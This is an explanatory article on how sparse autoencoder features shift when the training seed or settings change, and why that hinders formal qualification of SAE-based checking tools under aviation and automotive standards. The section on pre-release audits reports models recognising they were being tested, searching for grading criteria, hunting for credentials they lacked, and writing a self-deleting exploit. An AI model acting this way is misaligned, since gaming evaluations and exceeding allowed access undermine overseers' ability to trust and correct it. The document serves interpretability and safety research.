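# Seed and Hyperparameter Instability of Sparse Autoencoder Features as an Obstacle to Tool Qualification

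## Sparse autoencoders and their use as checking tools

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites the internal state of a larger network as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. Researchers train SAEs on language models because people can often name what a direction responds to, which they can rarely do with the raw internal state. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has also used SAEs as measuring instruments in its pre-release model audits. In safety-critical fields such as aviation, engineers must qualify a software tool before they can rely on its output without fully rechecking it. The qualification covers one fixed version and configuration of the tool, for a stated use. SAEs are hard to qualify this way because two SAEs that differ only in the random numbers used to start training learn partly different directions, and changing an SAE's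 size or sparsity also alters the directions.

### Activations, neurons and directions

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, the model has a list of numbers for each token, called activations, which is often thousands long. A list of $d$ numbers is also a vector, an arrow in a space of $d$ dimensions. Later layers compute from these vectors, so if the model detects that a sentence is ironic, that information must be encoded somewhere in them.

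Reading a network's activations one at a time mostly fails to show where it represents irony, even in parts of the network where each activation is the output of one neuron. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2026) describes the difficulty, known as polysemanticity, in which a single neuron fires in contexts with such different meanings that no simple explanation covers them. A neuron that fires on legal citations may also fire on recipes, so an auditor learns little from seeing it fire.

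A common explanation is that a model represents far more properties than it has neurons, so it stores each property as a direction across many neurons. SAEs rest on this assumption, which may not always hold. Paulo and Belrose mention research suggesting that some features are irreducibly nonlinear, in which case an SAE can only approximate them with directions.

### The encoder, the sparsity step and the decoder

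An SAE has $F$ units called latents, where $F$ is usually much larger than $d$. Each latent has an encoder vector, which determines when it fires, and a decoder vector, which is the direction it adds. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, use one general form for five SAE variants. With $x$ for the activation vector, it is

$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

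The encoder takes the dot product of $x$ with each encoder vector (a row of $W_{\text{enc}}$) and adds a bias, which gives one number per latent. The function $\sigma$ then sets most of these numbers to zero, producing $z$, the sparse list of latent activations. The decoder multiplies each nonzero activation by that latent's decoder vector (a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$), then sums the results and adds another bias to get the reconstruction $\hat{x}$. The set of decoder vectors is called the dictionary.

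Training adjusts the weights to make the following loss small over a very large number of activation vectors:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{reg}}(z)$$

The first term is the squared distance between the original vector and its reconstruction. The second, weighted by $\alpha$, penalizes too much activity in $z$, and training needs this penalty only for some choices of $\sigma$.

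The simplest $\sigma$ is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. ReLU alone does not make $z$ sparse, so designers add an L1 penalty, the sum of the latent activations. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) describes two side effects of this penalty. It shrinks the activations of latents that should be active, which makes the reconstruction worse. Training can also lower the penalty without making $z$ sparser, by lengthening the decoder vectors and shrinking the activations. Designers prevent this by fixing the length of every decoder vector at one.

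TopK keeps the $k$ largest values and zeroes the rest, so the loss needs no sparsity term, as *SplInterp* (2025) notes. JumpReLU zeroes every value that does not exceed a positive threshold. With JumpReLU, a designer cannot set the number of active latents directly and has to approach the desired number through resource-intensive tuning. The number of active latents is the sparsity level, written $k$ when the designer sets it and L0 when it is measured afterwards.

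In a toy example of the arithmetic, the activation vector has two entries, $x = (3.1,\ 4.2)$, and the SAE has four latents, no biases, and TopK with $k = 1$. Each latent's encoder vector equals its decoder vector, as it does at the start of Paulo and Belrose's training runs.

| Latent | Vector | Before the sparsity step | After TopK, $k=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 3.1 | 0 |
| 2 | (0, 1) | 4.2 | 0 |
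| 3 | (0.6, 0.8) | 5.22 | 5.22 |
| 4 | (0.8, −0.6) | −0.04 | 0 |

The reconstruction is 5.22 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3.132, 4.176), and the squared error is 0.032² + 0.024² = 0.0016, so one active latent represents the two raw numbers almost exactly. If $k$ is raised to 2 with the same weights, latent 2 is also active, the reconstruction becomes (3.132, 8.376), and the error rises to about 17.4. Training at $k = 2$ would have to change the weights until pairs of latents summed to a good reconstruction, so the sparsity level affects which directions the SAE learns.

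Real SAEs are far larger. Gerasimov and colleagues use 16,384 latents with $k = 64$ in their main experiments on GPT-2, a small early language model from OpenAI, so one latent in 256 is active on any token. Paulo and Belrose use up to 131,000 latents on Meta's Llama 3 8B.

### What the designer chooses and what training fixes

Before training, the designer sets the hyperparameters: the dictionary size, the sparsity level, the activation function $\sigma$, and the type and amount of data. The designer also chooses the layer whose activations the SAE will read. According to *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), recent work finds that the training objective, the sparsity mechanism and the scaling of the decoder vectors jointly determine the geometry of what an SAE learns. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) argues that an incorrect L0 produces incorrect features.

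The seed is the number that fixes the random choices in training, here chiefly the initial weights. Unlike with hyperparameters, there is no engineering reason to prefer one seed to another, which may be why the seed is easily overlooked. Paulo and Belrose learned in personal communication with Google DeepMind's interpretability team that every SAE in the team's Gemma Scope collection started from the same seed. They think another group's success in matching features between those SAEs likely depended on this. To isolate the effect of the seed, Paulo and Belrose trained their own SAEs on the same data in the same order and changed only the initialisation. Gerasimov and colleagues did much the same with 96 SAEs.

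Once training ends, an SAE's weights are fixed. Its encoder computes $z$ in a single forward pass, whereas older sparse-coding methods ran a new optimisation for each input. The forward pass involves no randomness, so the same SAE always returns the same latents for the same activation vector, apart from rounding differences.

During training, BatchTopK applies its limit on active latents to a whole batch of inputs, so whether a latent stays active on one token can depend on the other tokens in the batch. *Sparse but Wrong* removes this dependence after training by converting the SAE to JumpReLU with one global threshold. A finished SAE therefore gives the same latents for the same input, and the instability of SAEs arises between training runs.

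People or a language model label the latents after training. In Paulo and Belrose's pipeline, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters reads 40 text examples that activate a latent and writes a short explanation. The same model then receives the explanation with fresh examples and must pick out those that activate the latent. For SAEs with about 32,000 latents, the explanations scored 0.72 on average, where guessing would score about 0.5, so each label is a rough hypothesis about what the latent represents. Paulo and Belrose use "latent" for the pair of vectors and "feature" for the concept that the pair may represent. The distinction is useful because a tool computes with latents, which its user interprets as features.

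### An invented check

A hypothetical tool will serve throughout. Suppose a developer trains an SAE with 32,768 latents on one layer of its model. Latent 14,203 fires on passages in which a speaker holds something back, and the developer labels it "concealing information". The developer then builds a check on the model's answers. For each answer the check computes the activation of latent 14,203 at every token $t$, and it flags the answer if the highest value exceeds a threshold $T$:

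$$\text{flag if } \max_t\, z_{14203}(x_t) > T$$

Flagged answers go to a human reviewer, and the rest are sent without human review. This example is invented, including the latent, its number, its label and the check.

The developer must keep four things for the check to work: the SAE's weights, the latent index 14,203, the label, and the threshold $T$. Training produces only the weights. The developer chose the other three afterwards for this particular set of weights, by looking at what it had produced. The user of the check never sees the other 32,767 latents, so the dictionary's average quality matters little to them.

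### SAE features in pre-release audits

Real uses have been looser than this. Most of the public record comes from system cards, in which developers report their tests of new models. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, from September 2025, describes a white-box audit, which examines the model's internals as well as its behaviour. To Anthropic's knowledge, this was the first such audit of a frontier language model before release.

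Anthropic trained an SAE on the middle layer of one snapshot of the model and confirmed that reconstruction error and sparsity stayed stable on other snapshots. It then looked for latents that had grown more active between an early snapshot and the final one. On tests for misaligned behaviour, several latents related to fake or fictional content ranked among the top ten. The card cites them by number and label, such as 462980, "Fake or suspicious content". Another is numbered 1016802, which implies a dictionary of more than a million latents.

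The finding suggested that the model increasingly recognised when it was being tested. To see whether this affected its conduct, Anthropic suppressed these directions, and others it suspected, while the model worked through 100 scenarios designed to tempt it into misconduct. The model misbehaved in none of the scenarios without suppression, but in up to 8–9 percent when some of the directions were suppressed. Suppressing ten randomly chosen SAE directions at the same strength produced no misconduct, which is decent evidence that the directions Anthropic had selected mattered.

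The same latents did poorly as detectors on individual transcripts. Among an earlier snapshot's responses that did not openly mention being in a test, four of the latents separated good conduct from bad only slightly better than chance. This is the more relevant result for a check like the one on latent 14,203.

In February 2026 Anthropic listed SAE features among several interpretability methods it had tried as practical tools for assessing Claude Opus 4.6. The closest real parallel to the invented check came in April, with Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic chose SAE features for concepts including deception and reward hacking, sampled transcripts from the model's training, and took each feature's maximum activation on each transcript. It flagged a transcript when a feature's maximum reached the 99th percentile of a calibration set.

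A pipeline built on Claude grouped the flagged transcripts and discarded groups in which the feature had fired for uninteresting reasons, such as the model reading a text about deception. People then reviewed the most concerning groups. In one transcript, a "strategic manipulation" feature fired while the model searched the file system for the criteria that would be used to grade its work. In a separate investigation of an early version of the model, a feature for concealed or deceptive actions fired as the model wrote a configuration line that triggered an exploit, which the model had designed to delete itself afterwards.

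The same card suggests that a feature's label can leave out part of what the feature encodes. In one transcript, the model was searching for credentials it had not been given. When Anthropic amplified a feature labelled "unsafe and risky code", the model largely stopped searching and often refused the task. Anthropic interprets the feature as encoding both the risky act and disapproval of it, so a high activation may accompany either misconduct or restraint.

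Anthropic's practice had changed by July 2026. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 bases the white-box analysis on natural language autoencoders, which turn the activations at each token into a short description in words, and reports no SAE features. An AI investigator reads these descriptions and looks for places where they differ from the model's visible reasoning. In an expense-auditing task that never mentioned a grader, one description read "maybe the grader is lenient".

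All of these cards come from one company, so they provide little evidence about the rest of the industry. Switching to natural language autoencoders also doesn't solve the problem with retraining, since they are trained too. Anthropic cautions in the Mythos Preview card that the part that writes the descriptions may confabulate details. An SAE at least offers a fixed direction and a number to compare with a threshold, which a repeatable check needs.

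### The hope of a complete list

In these audits, SAE features mostly supplied leads, which other experiments and human reviewers then followed up. Researchers had once hoped for much more. Paulo and Belrose quote a 2022 ambition to "identify and enumerate over all features in a model", and a 2023 suggestion that one might then check that "a model will never lie". Tests on sample questions can't establish this, because they show only that the model did not lie on those questions. With a complete list of features, an auditor could in principle find everything in the model that takes part in lying and reason about all of it.

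Paulo and Belrose observe that this hope seems to assume that the network has a single objective decomposition, which SAEs can uncover. When they trained SAEs on Llama 3 8B and changed only the random seed, the SAEs shared only 30 percent of their features.

The check on latent 14,203 doesn't need a complete list, provided that this one latent tracks concealment well enough. But the developer will eventually have to train a new SAE, if only because a new model has new activations. Latents have no inherent order, so number 14,203 in the new dictionary will almost certainly respond to something else. The developer would have to search for a counterpart, might not find one, and would have to redo the label and threshold even if it did. It is unclear whether the retrained tool would still be the same tool.

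## What tool qualification fixes

Aviation engineers face a version of this problem whenever a software tool they rely on changes, and they have a written procedure for it. DO-178C sets out how to develop and check software that runs on aircraft. Its companion, DO-330, covers the tools engineers use to write and check it. The standards bodies RTCA, in the United States, and EUROCAE, in Europe, issued the two documents in December 2011 and January 2012. The FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017), an advisory circular from the US aviation regulator, accepts them as one way, but not the only way, to show that software meets the airworthiness rules. EASA's *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178* (2017) does the same for Europe.

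Both documents must be bought, so outsiders mostly learn their contents from regulators and guides. *DO-330/ED-215 Benefits of the New Tool Qualification Document* (Pothon, 2013) paraphrases DO-330 for tool users and vendors. Engineers at Airbus and AdaCore, among others, contributed to or reviewed it.

### When a tool needs qualification

Tool qualification first appeared in DO-178B, the 1992 edition that DO-178C replaced. DO-178B gives the aim as "confidence at least equivalent to that of the process(es) eliminated, reduced, or automated". The benchmark is therefore the work the tool takes over, often an engineer reading code line by line.

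The FAA's *Order 8110.49* (2003) reduces the decision to three questions. The applicant, meaning the company that seeks approval, has to qualify the tool only if the answer to all three is yes:

1. Could the tool insert an error into the airborne software, or fail to detect one that is already there?
2. Will the tool's output go unconfirmed by any other verification activity?
3. Will the applicant use the output to meet or replace one of the standard's objectives?

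Take an invented example without any AI in it. A supplier of flight-control software uses a static analyser, a program that examines source code without running it. Version 4.1 of the analyser checks the code against the supplier's coding standard and lists the violations. As long as engineers also review every file against the same standard, the answer to the second question is no and the analyser needs no qualification. Once the engineers stop reviewing and accept a clean report as proof, all three answers are yes. (The check on latent 14,203 is in much the same position, since nobody reviews the answers it leaves unflagged.)

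Many applicants prefer to keep checking a tool's output rather than qualify the tool. Kornecki's *Software Development Tools for Safety-Critical, Real-Time Systems Handbook* (2007), which the FAA sponsored but did not adopt as policy, looked for qualified tools of the kind that produce airborne code and found only a handful. According to Kornecki, the current process makes engineers verify the result of each transformation anyway, so they gain nothing from a large effort on qualification.

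Verifying a tool's output earns less certification credit than qualifying the tool. Certification credit is a regulator's acceptance that a process, product or demonstration satisfies a requirement. According to *Dissimilar tools* (Pothon, 2015), an applicant who verifies the code from an unqualified generator can claim credit for some objectives about that code, but cannot reduce the testing that follows. With a qualified generator, the applicant may also be able to claim credit for some of the testing.

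### Three criteria and five levels

DO-178C sorts tools by the harm a malfunction could do. Criterion 1 applies if the tool's output becomes part of the airborne software, as a code generator's does. Criteria 2 and 3 apply to tools that can miss an error but not introduce one. Under criterion 3, the applicant relies on the tool only for the check it performs. Under criterion 2, the applicant also uses the result to justify dropping or reducing another verification step, or a development step that could affect the airborne software.

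The same analyser can fall under criterion 2 or criterion 3. It is a criterion 3 tool if the supplier uses it only to claim that the source code conforms to the coding standard. If the supplier also uses it to prove that a certain kind of arithmetic overflow never occurs, and drops the tests for that overflow, the analyser comes under criterion 2, even though the tool itself is unchanged. Pothon likewise says that the difference lies in the credit the applicant claims, not in the tool's functions. DO-178C relies on several successive checks to catch errors, and a criterion 2 claim removes one of them, so the standard requires more confidence in the tool.

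The criterion and the software level together determine the tool qualification level (TQL). Software levels run from A to D, according to the worst failure the software could contribute to. There are five TQLs, of which TQL-1 is the most demanding.

| Criterion | Level A (catastrophic) | Level B (hazardous) | Level C (major) | Level D (minor) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: the tool could insert an error | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
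| 2: the tool could miss an error, and its result replaces other work | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| 3: the tool could miss an error | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

According to the FAA order, tools that only check code face lighter qualification requirements because a bad line reaches the aircraft only if the development process introduces the error and the tool then misses it, whereas a code generator can introduce an error by itself.

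Pothon also describes a way for an applicant to raise a tool's qualification level over time. The applicant first qualifies the tool at TQL-5 under criterion 3 and keeps records while using it. If the records show that another verification activity never finds an error, the applicant can propose to drop that activity and requalify the tool at TQL-4, with the service history as part of the evidence.

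### What the user shows at TQL-5

DO-330 separates the tool user, who works with the tool on a project, from the tool developer, who built it. Seven of its objectives typically belong to the user. They can be paraphrased roughly as follows:

1. Establish that the tool needs qualification, and at which level.
2. Define the tool operational requirements.
3. Install the tool in its operational environment.
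4. Verify the operational requirements themselves.
5. Verify, in the operational environment, that the tool meets them.
6. Validate the requirements by review or analysis, to confirm that they are complete and relevant for the credit claimed.
7. Validate the tool's behaviour by running it in the operational environment, to confirm that it does everything the project needs.

Most of the rest depends on the tool operational requirements, a document in which the user states what the tool has to do, how people will use it and where it will run. Under the FAA order, the document for a verification tool should cover at least the functions that the qualification tests will verify, the operating system and any special hardware, and whatever else a user needs to install and operate the tool. The order also gives, as an example of something to consider, an analysis of what the tool will *not* do and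 the extra checklists or test cases that would cover the gap. For the analyser, this could be a list of the coding rules it cannot check, each assigned to a human reviewer.

Verification and validation are easy to confuse here. Suppose the coding standard has 60 rules and the supplier's requirements document lists 55 of them. If testing shows that the analyser detects violations of all 55, objective 5 is satisfied. Objective 6 is not, because the supplier wants to claim credit for conformance to the whole standard. Testing against the document cannot reveal the five missing rules, so someone has to compare the document with that claim.

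None of this requires anything from the company that wrote the analyser. At TQL-5 the user treats the tool as a closed box and shows that it meets the operational requirements under normal conditions. According to Pothon, the committee that wrote DO-330 meant to keep the rigour for verification tools at its old level so that applicants would go on using them. A commercial vendor may refuse to release its design documents, and a rule that demanded them would push engineers back to checking by hand. It also helps that the claim is limited, because at this level the tool can miss errors but cannot introduce them, and in the criterion 3 case the applicant has given up only the check that the tool performs.

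TQL-5 also requires the user to identify and archive the exact items that make up the tool's configuration, and someone to confirm that the work followed the approved plans. DO-330 added an objective, at every level, to analyse how the tool's known problems affect the operational requirements. Pothon concedes that this may be difficult for a user without vendor data, but the committee kept the objective because a known limitation of the tool might reduce the credit the user can claim.

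### What TQL-4 adds

At TQL-4, the tool can no longer be treated as a black box. DO-330 requires a second document, the tool requirements, which must describe every function and feature of the tool, including any that the operational requirements leave out because the user does not need them. It must also give some detail of the tool's architecture, and someone must verify that the tool complies with the document.

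The difference exists because a function nobody uses can still affect the functions people do use. A complete list exposes any function that doesn't trace back to a user's need, and engineers then evaluate whether it disturbs the outputs that matter. For example, if the analyser has an undocumented mode that skips very long files to save memory, tests on ordinary files may never trigger it, but a description of all functions should include it. Usually only the developer can write such a description.

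According to Pothon, an applicant who can't get the data can instead qualify the tool at TQL-5 and claim credit only for what the tool checks directly. If the tool is commercial, the applicant can also produce the missing data under DO-330's section on such tools. That section also divides the operational requirements between vendor and user. The vendor writes a general part and tests the tool against it. Each user then adds the details and limits of its own project and validates the tool against the full set.

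### One project at a time

DO-178B states that "a tool may be qualified only for use on a specific system", and that using it on other systems may need further qualification. The applicant declares in the project's certification plan that it intends to use the tool, and the regulator judges the tool as part of that project. Pothon reports that industry would like to reuse qualified tools without further work, but says this is impossible. The parties can reduce that work by packaging user-dependent data separately from the rest.

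Because of this arrangement, Kornecki found no central record of which tools had passed qualification. Only the applicant who had qualified a tool on a given project kept the data, and Kornecki learned most of what there was to report by word of mouth.

In *The Qualification of Software Tools in Safety-Related Development*, Bagnara (2021) calls talk of "certified tools" a marketing hoax, because a tool can only be qualified in its specific context of use and the final responsibility lies with the user. A vendor can supply a qualification kit of documents and tests, and Bagnara estimates that a good kit cuts the effort by a factor of ten to a hundred. That estimate warrants some caution because Bagnara, a professor at Parma, is also chief technology officer of the tool vendor BUGSENG.

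### Version, configuration, use case and environment

The car industry's functional safety standard, ISO 26262, uses different terms for much the same idea. Part 8, clause 11 of the 2018 edition covers confidence in software tools. In Bagnara's paraphrase, the user first determines the tool's identification, configuration, use case and the environment it will run in. The user also determines the qualification methods and the highest safety integrity level of the car functions involved, on a scale from A to D, with D the strictest.

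Qualification fixes a tool's configuration as well as its version, because the version number alone does not determine what the tool does. Bagnara's example is a static analyser for C. The 1999 edition of C leaves 112 behaviours for each compiler to define, and each can take at least two forms, which allows more than $2^{112}$, or about $5 \times 10^{33}$, dialects. The analyser has to match the dialect that the project's compiler uses with its current options. If one compiler option changes, the same version of the analyser may be analysing the wrong program. Validation under ISO 26262 therefore has to take place in the user's environment, with the exact configuration that the user runs in production.

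Under ISO 26262, the engineer then derives a tool confidence level for each use case. *Determining Potential Errors in Tool Chains* (Wildmoser, Philipps and Slotosch) explains the steps for the 2011 edition. The engineer first determines whether a tool failure could introduce a safety-related fault into the product or let one go undetected. If it could, the engineer lists the possible failures and looks for measures in the development process that prevent or detect each one. The possible impact and the chance of detection together determine the confidence level, from TCL1 to TCL3. Tools at TCL2 or TCL3 require qualification.

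Their small example uses three programs to package a software release. Zip compresses the files, and Diff compares the unpacked files with the originals. Zip might corrupt a file's content, but Diff would probably reveal it, so the team does not need much confidence in Zip itself. If the team later drops the comparison to save time, the required confidence in Zip goes up, even though Zip has not changed. As in aviation, the rating applies to the tool as used in a particular process.

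Bagnara adds that the ISO 26262 process is not very different from those in other functional safety standards. The slides list several, including IEC 61508 for industry in general, EN 50128 for railways and IEC 62304 for medical devices.

### Only deterministic tools

DO-178B allows only deterministic tools to qualify, a rule that seems especially relevant to tools that involve randomness. It defines deterministic tools as those that produce "the same output for the same input data when operating in the same environment". Kornecki points out that this definition does not specify how the tool generates its output, so one could read it as requiring no proof about the tool's internal behaviour. It also leaves some doubt about what counts as part of the tool. A program on a networked workstation constantly calls on the operating system, and an applicant who had to verify those parts as well would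 need full visibility of the operating system.

The FAA considered it often too restrictive to require that a deterministic tool always give exactly the same output for the same apparent input. Under its 2003 order, a tool whose output varies can still count as deterministic if the applicant shows that every possible variation of the output from a given input would be correct under any appropriate verification.

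The order's example is a program that stores the meaning of an engineer's diagrams in tables. The user can't control the sequence of the table entries, which affects the output, so two runs may give different files. If the applicant can show that any such file is correct, the program may qualify. The order doesn't extend this allowance to tools that affect the final executable code on the aircraft, which must meet the strict reading.

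The FAA's *Order 8110.49A* removed this interpretation when it cancelled the older version and deleted chapters 5 to 16, including the chapter on tools. The rule it interpreted can still apply, however. The FAA's 2017 circular lets companies with established DO-178B processes continue to use them on new projects, including for tool qualification, if they meet certain conditions. One is that the company does not claim to have satisfied DO-178C.

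On either reading, the rule concerns repeatability, meaning whether one finished tool gives the same output when run twice. A trained SAE does, apart from rounding. The wording does not cover whether the developer could build the same tool again. That question hardly arises in this form for conventional software, because the developer keeps the source code and starts the next version from it.

### When something changes

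Pothon summarises the three situations DO-330 distinguishes for a tool that has already been qualified. In the simplest, the user reuses the tool unchanged. The old qualification carries over if the version, qualification data, operational requirements and operational environment are all the same, and if the new use calls for the same level or a lower one. A supplier that qualified its analyser at TQL-5 can't carry that qualification over to a use that needs TQL-4.

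In the second situation, only the environment changes, for instance because the supplier buys new workstations. The user then carries out an impact analysis, which may be short, to decide which evidence still holds. The user shows that the developer's test environment still represents the one in which the tool now runs, and reviews its own verification and validation again. The developer does not have to take part.

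The third situation is a change to the tool itself. DO-330 again calls for an impact analysis, which has to identify what needs verifying again. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026), which uses DO-330 as an analogy for keeping AI governance documents up to date, describes the result as requalification, with its scope set by the impact analysis. In its account, the test is whether the change affects "the relationship between tool outputs and certification objectives", not merely whether the tool has changed, and the applicant bears the burden of proof.

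The regulators' documents all call for an assessment when a qualified tool changes. Under the FAA's circular, if a verification tool was qualified under DO-178B and now needs TQL-5, applicants can either analyse the impact of a change and reverify the tool under the old process, or requalify it under DO-330. The older FAA order asked for an impact analysis of all changes to qualified tools, including the effects on the product and on other tools. Under EASA's guidance, when a company modifies its airborne software, the impact analysis for that software has to address any new tool version and any new way of using an old tool.

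Back to the supplier with its analyser. The vendor releases version 4.2, and the release notes list three changes. The vendor has fixed rule 17, which used to miss some violations, has rewritten the part that reads source files, and has added an optional rule 61. The supplier qualified version 4.1 with 3,000 tests. (Bagnara says a checker for MISRA C, a widely used coding standard, requires thousands.) A plausible impact analysis would come out like this:

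| Evidence for version 4.1 | Does it hold for version 4.2? |
|---|---|
| Decision that the tool needs TQL-5 | Yes, because the supplier still uses the tool in the same way |
| Operational requirements and their review | Yes, as long as the supplier leaves rule 61 off |
| The 3,000 test programs and expected results | Yes, with new cases for the repaired part of rule 17 |
| Results of running those tests | No, because every rule depends on the part that reads source files |
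| Installation record | No, the supplier has to install and record the new version |
| Analysis of known problems | No, the new version has its own list |

The supplier also has to confirm that rule 61, though switched off, does not interfere with the other rules. It must also find out whether version 4.1 passed code that breaks rule 17. Running version 4.2 on the existing code would reveal the violations that the repaired rule now catches.

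So after the upgrade the supplier has to rerun all the tests and do some paperwork, but it doesn't have to start over. If the vendor had changed only rule 17 and could show that the other rules share no code with it, the supplier might have had to rerun only a few dozen tests. If the vendor had replaced the whole method of analysis, hardly any of the old results would still be valid, but the supplier could still use the requirements and most of the test programs.

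Frequent releases make tool qualification burdensome. *ESBMC* (2026), a survey of the formal software verifier of that name, ranks qualification under DO-330 as the most significant of five gaps between the tool and its use in certified projects. Qualification would require a statement of the tool's intended behaviour and the limits of its coverage, a verification plan, a process for reporting and resolving anomalies, and a system to keep developers on the qualified version. The survey describes an acute tension between these requirements and the rapid development of a research tool, since each release that changes the tool's capabilities may need requalification.

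The impact analysis for version 4.2 was manageable because the vendor knew what it had changed and rule 17 was still recognisably the same rule afterwards. A developer who retrains an SAE does not know at first which features have changed, or which new feature, if any, corresponds to an old one.

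## How many features recur when only the seed changes

Several groups have measured how many of an SAE's latents have a counterpart in a second SAE. Most studied the mildest version of the developer's problem, in which the model, data and hyperparameters stay the same and only the seed changes. The reported share of features with a counterpart ranges from 30 percent to more than 90 percent. The studies used different SAEs and different ways of counting, and it takes some work to separate the effects of the two.

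### Matching latents before comparing them

Latents have no inherent order, so comparing latent 14,203 in the old SAE with latent 14,203 in the new one would reveal little. Shuffling the latents of a finished SAE, while keeping each latent's encoder vector, bias and decoder vector together, leaves every reconstruction unchanged but makes nearly every index refer to a different latent. Paulo and Belrose point out that two training runs could likewise learn the same features and store them in a different order. Any sensible comparison must therefore treat the shuffled copy as the same SAE.

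Researchers therefore match the latents first and then check how close the matched latents are. They usually measure closeness by cosine similarity:

$$\cos(a, b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}$$

The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. A cosine of 0.7 corresponds to an angle of about 46 degrees.

The simplest matching method pairs each latent in SAE A with the latent in SAE B that has the highest cosine similarity to it. Several latents in A can match the same latent in B. The average of these highest similarities is the mean maximum cosine similarity. *Ablating Archetypes* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) traces this measure to the first public report on SAEs for interpretability, from 2022.

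The other method gives each latent in A its own partner in B. Out of all possible one-to-one pairings $\pi$, it picks the one with the highest total cosine:

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi} \sum_{i=1}^{F} \cos(a_i, b_{\pi(i)})$$

The Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for assignment problems, finds this pairing without trying every possibility. In a made-up example with three latents per SAE, the decoder vectors have these cosines:

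| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| A2 | 0.30 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| A3 | 0.25 | 0.74 | 0.40 |

The highest values in the three rows are 0.95, 0.72 and 0.74. With a threshold of 0.7, maximum cosine therefore counts all three latents as matched, although B2 is the best match for both A2 and A3. The Hungarian algorithm can use B2 only once. Pairing B2 with A2 would leave A3 with 0.40, for a total of 0.95 + 0.72 + 0.40 = 2.07. The algorithm instead pairs B2 with A3 and B3 with A2, which gives a higher total of 0.95 + 0.74 + 0.68 = 2.37. Only two of these pairs exceed 0.7, so this method counts two of the three latents as matched.

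Maximum cosine can also give a different result depending on whether one starts from A or B. The highest values in the columns are 0.95, 0.74 and 0.68, so only two of B's three latents have a match in A, although all three of A's latents have one in B. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) averages over both directions to avoid this problem.

In real SAEs, the choice between the two methods seems to matter much less than in the example. Paulo and Belrose found that the Hungarian algorithm paired most latents with their nearest neighbours, and that switching to maximum cosine barely changed the fraction of shared features. Gerasimov and colleagues found that, of the latents matched by at least one method, 97.8 percent were matched by both.

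Maximum cosine takes much less computation than the Hungarian algorithm, whose running time grows with the cube of the number of latents, so that doubling the dictionary makes it about eight times slower. According to an earlier EleutherAI blog post on Paulo and Belrose's experiments, the Hungarian algorithm takes 8 hours and more than 300 gigabytes of memory for SAEs with 131,000 latents. The dictionary in the Claude Sonnet 4.5 audit apparently had more than a million latents, which would make the same program impractical.

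### Paulo and Belrose's count

Paulo and Belrose use a stricter test than either method alone. They run the Hungarian algorithm once on the encoder vectors and once on the decoder vectors, and count a feature as shared only if both runs pair the same two latents and both cosine similarities exceed 0.7. A latent's encoder and decoder vectors start out identical but can diverge during training, so a latent in the new SAE might add the same direction as one in the old SAE while firing on different inputs.

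They first applied this test to two SAEs with 32,768 latents on Pythia 160M, a small research language model from EleutherAI. The SAEs read the output of the model's sixth MLP, the block of neurons inside a layer. Both used TopK and were trained on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. They shared 42 percent of their features, and in the 2025 preprint of the paper, Paulo and Belrose inferred that close to 60 percent of learned features could depend on the seed. The 30 percent figure for Llama 3 8B comes from the same test on SAEs with 131,000 latents.

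The EleutherAI post gives 53 percent for what looks like the same experiment, with the same model, layer, dictionary size, amount of data and definition of a shared feature. Paulo and Belrose don't explain the drop to 42 percent in the later paper. The exact percentage is probably less reliable than the general finding that about half the features failed to recur.

Comparing more SAEs increases the share of latents with a counterpart in at least one other SAE, but only slowly. Paulo and Belrose trained seven more SAEs on Pythia, for nine in total, and matched all 36 pairs. On average, about 35 percent of an SAE's latents had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

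If each latent had a 42 percent chance of having a counterpart in each new SAE, independently of the others, the fraction still unmatched after eight attempts would be $0.58^8$, or about 1 percent. The real figure is 35 percent, so some latents must recur almost every time and others hardly ever. It therefore makes sense to estimate a reappearance probability for each latent separately. Paulo and Belrose also found that a curve levelling off above zero fitted their counts significantly better than one falling to zero. This suggests that some latents may never have a counterpart, although nine SAEs are few to extrapolate from.

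The invented check also uses an SAE with 32,768 latents. If Paulo and Belrose's result carried over to the developer's model, a typical latent would have a slightly less than 50% chance of having a counterpart after retraining, though latent 14,203 might not be typical.

### Unmatched latents can have good labels

To test whether the latents that fail to recur are mostly meaningless, Paulo and Belrose compared the scores that their labelling pipeline gave to the explanations of different latents. If the non-recurring latents were mostly meaningless, a developer could build checks only on clearly interpretable latents and expect to find them again.

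Latents with counterparts in more SAEs scored higher on average, but a significant fraction of the latents that appeared in only one SAE also scored well. Some of the pairs that Paulo and Belrose list are below, with the scores in brackets (chance is about 0.5).

| Cosine | Latent in the first SAE | Its match in the second SAE |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | Abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases (0.87) | One or a few characters inside a longer word (0.56) |
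| 0.27 | "The" and other common words in legal language (0.91) | Punctuation and short words that join clauses (0.46) |
| 0.75 | Percent symbols after numbers (0.95) | Percent symbols, usually after numbers (0.97) |
| 0.97 | Adverbs of frequency, such as "often" (0.94) | Adverbs of frequency, such as "often" (0.99) |

Paulo and Belrose selected the poorly matched pairs for a high score in the first SAE and a low one in the second, so the examples show that such cases exist but are little evidence of how common they are. A developer who had built a tool on the Supreme Court latent would still have found nothing resembling it in the second SAE. A clear label for latent 14,203 is only weak evidence that the latent will recur when the seed changes.

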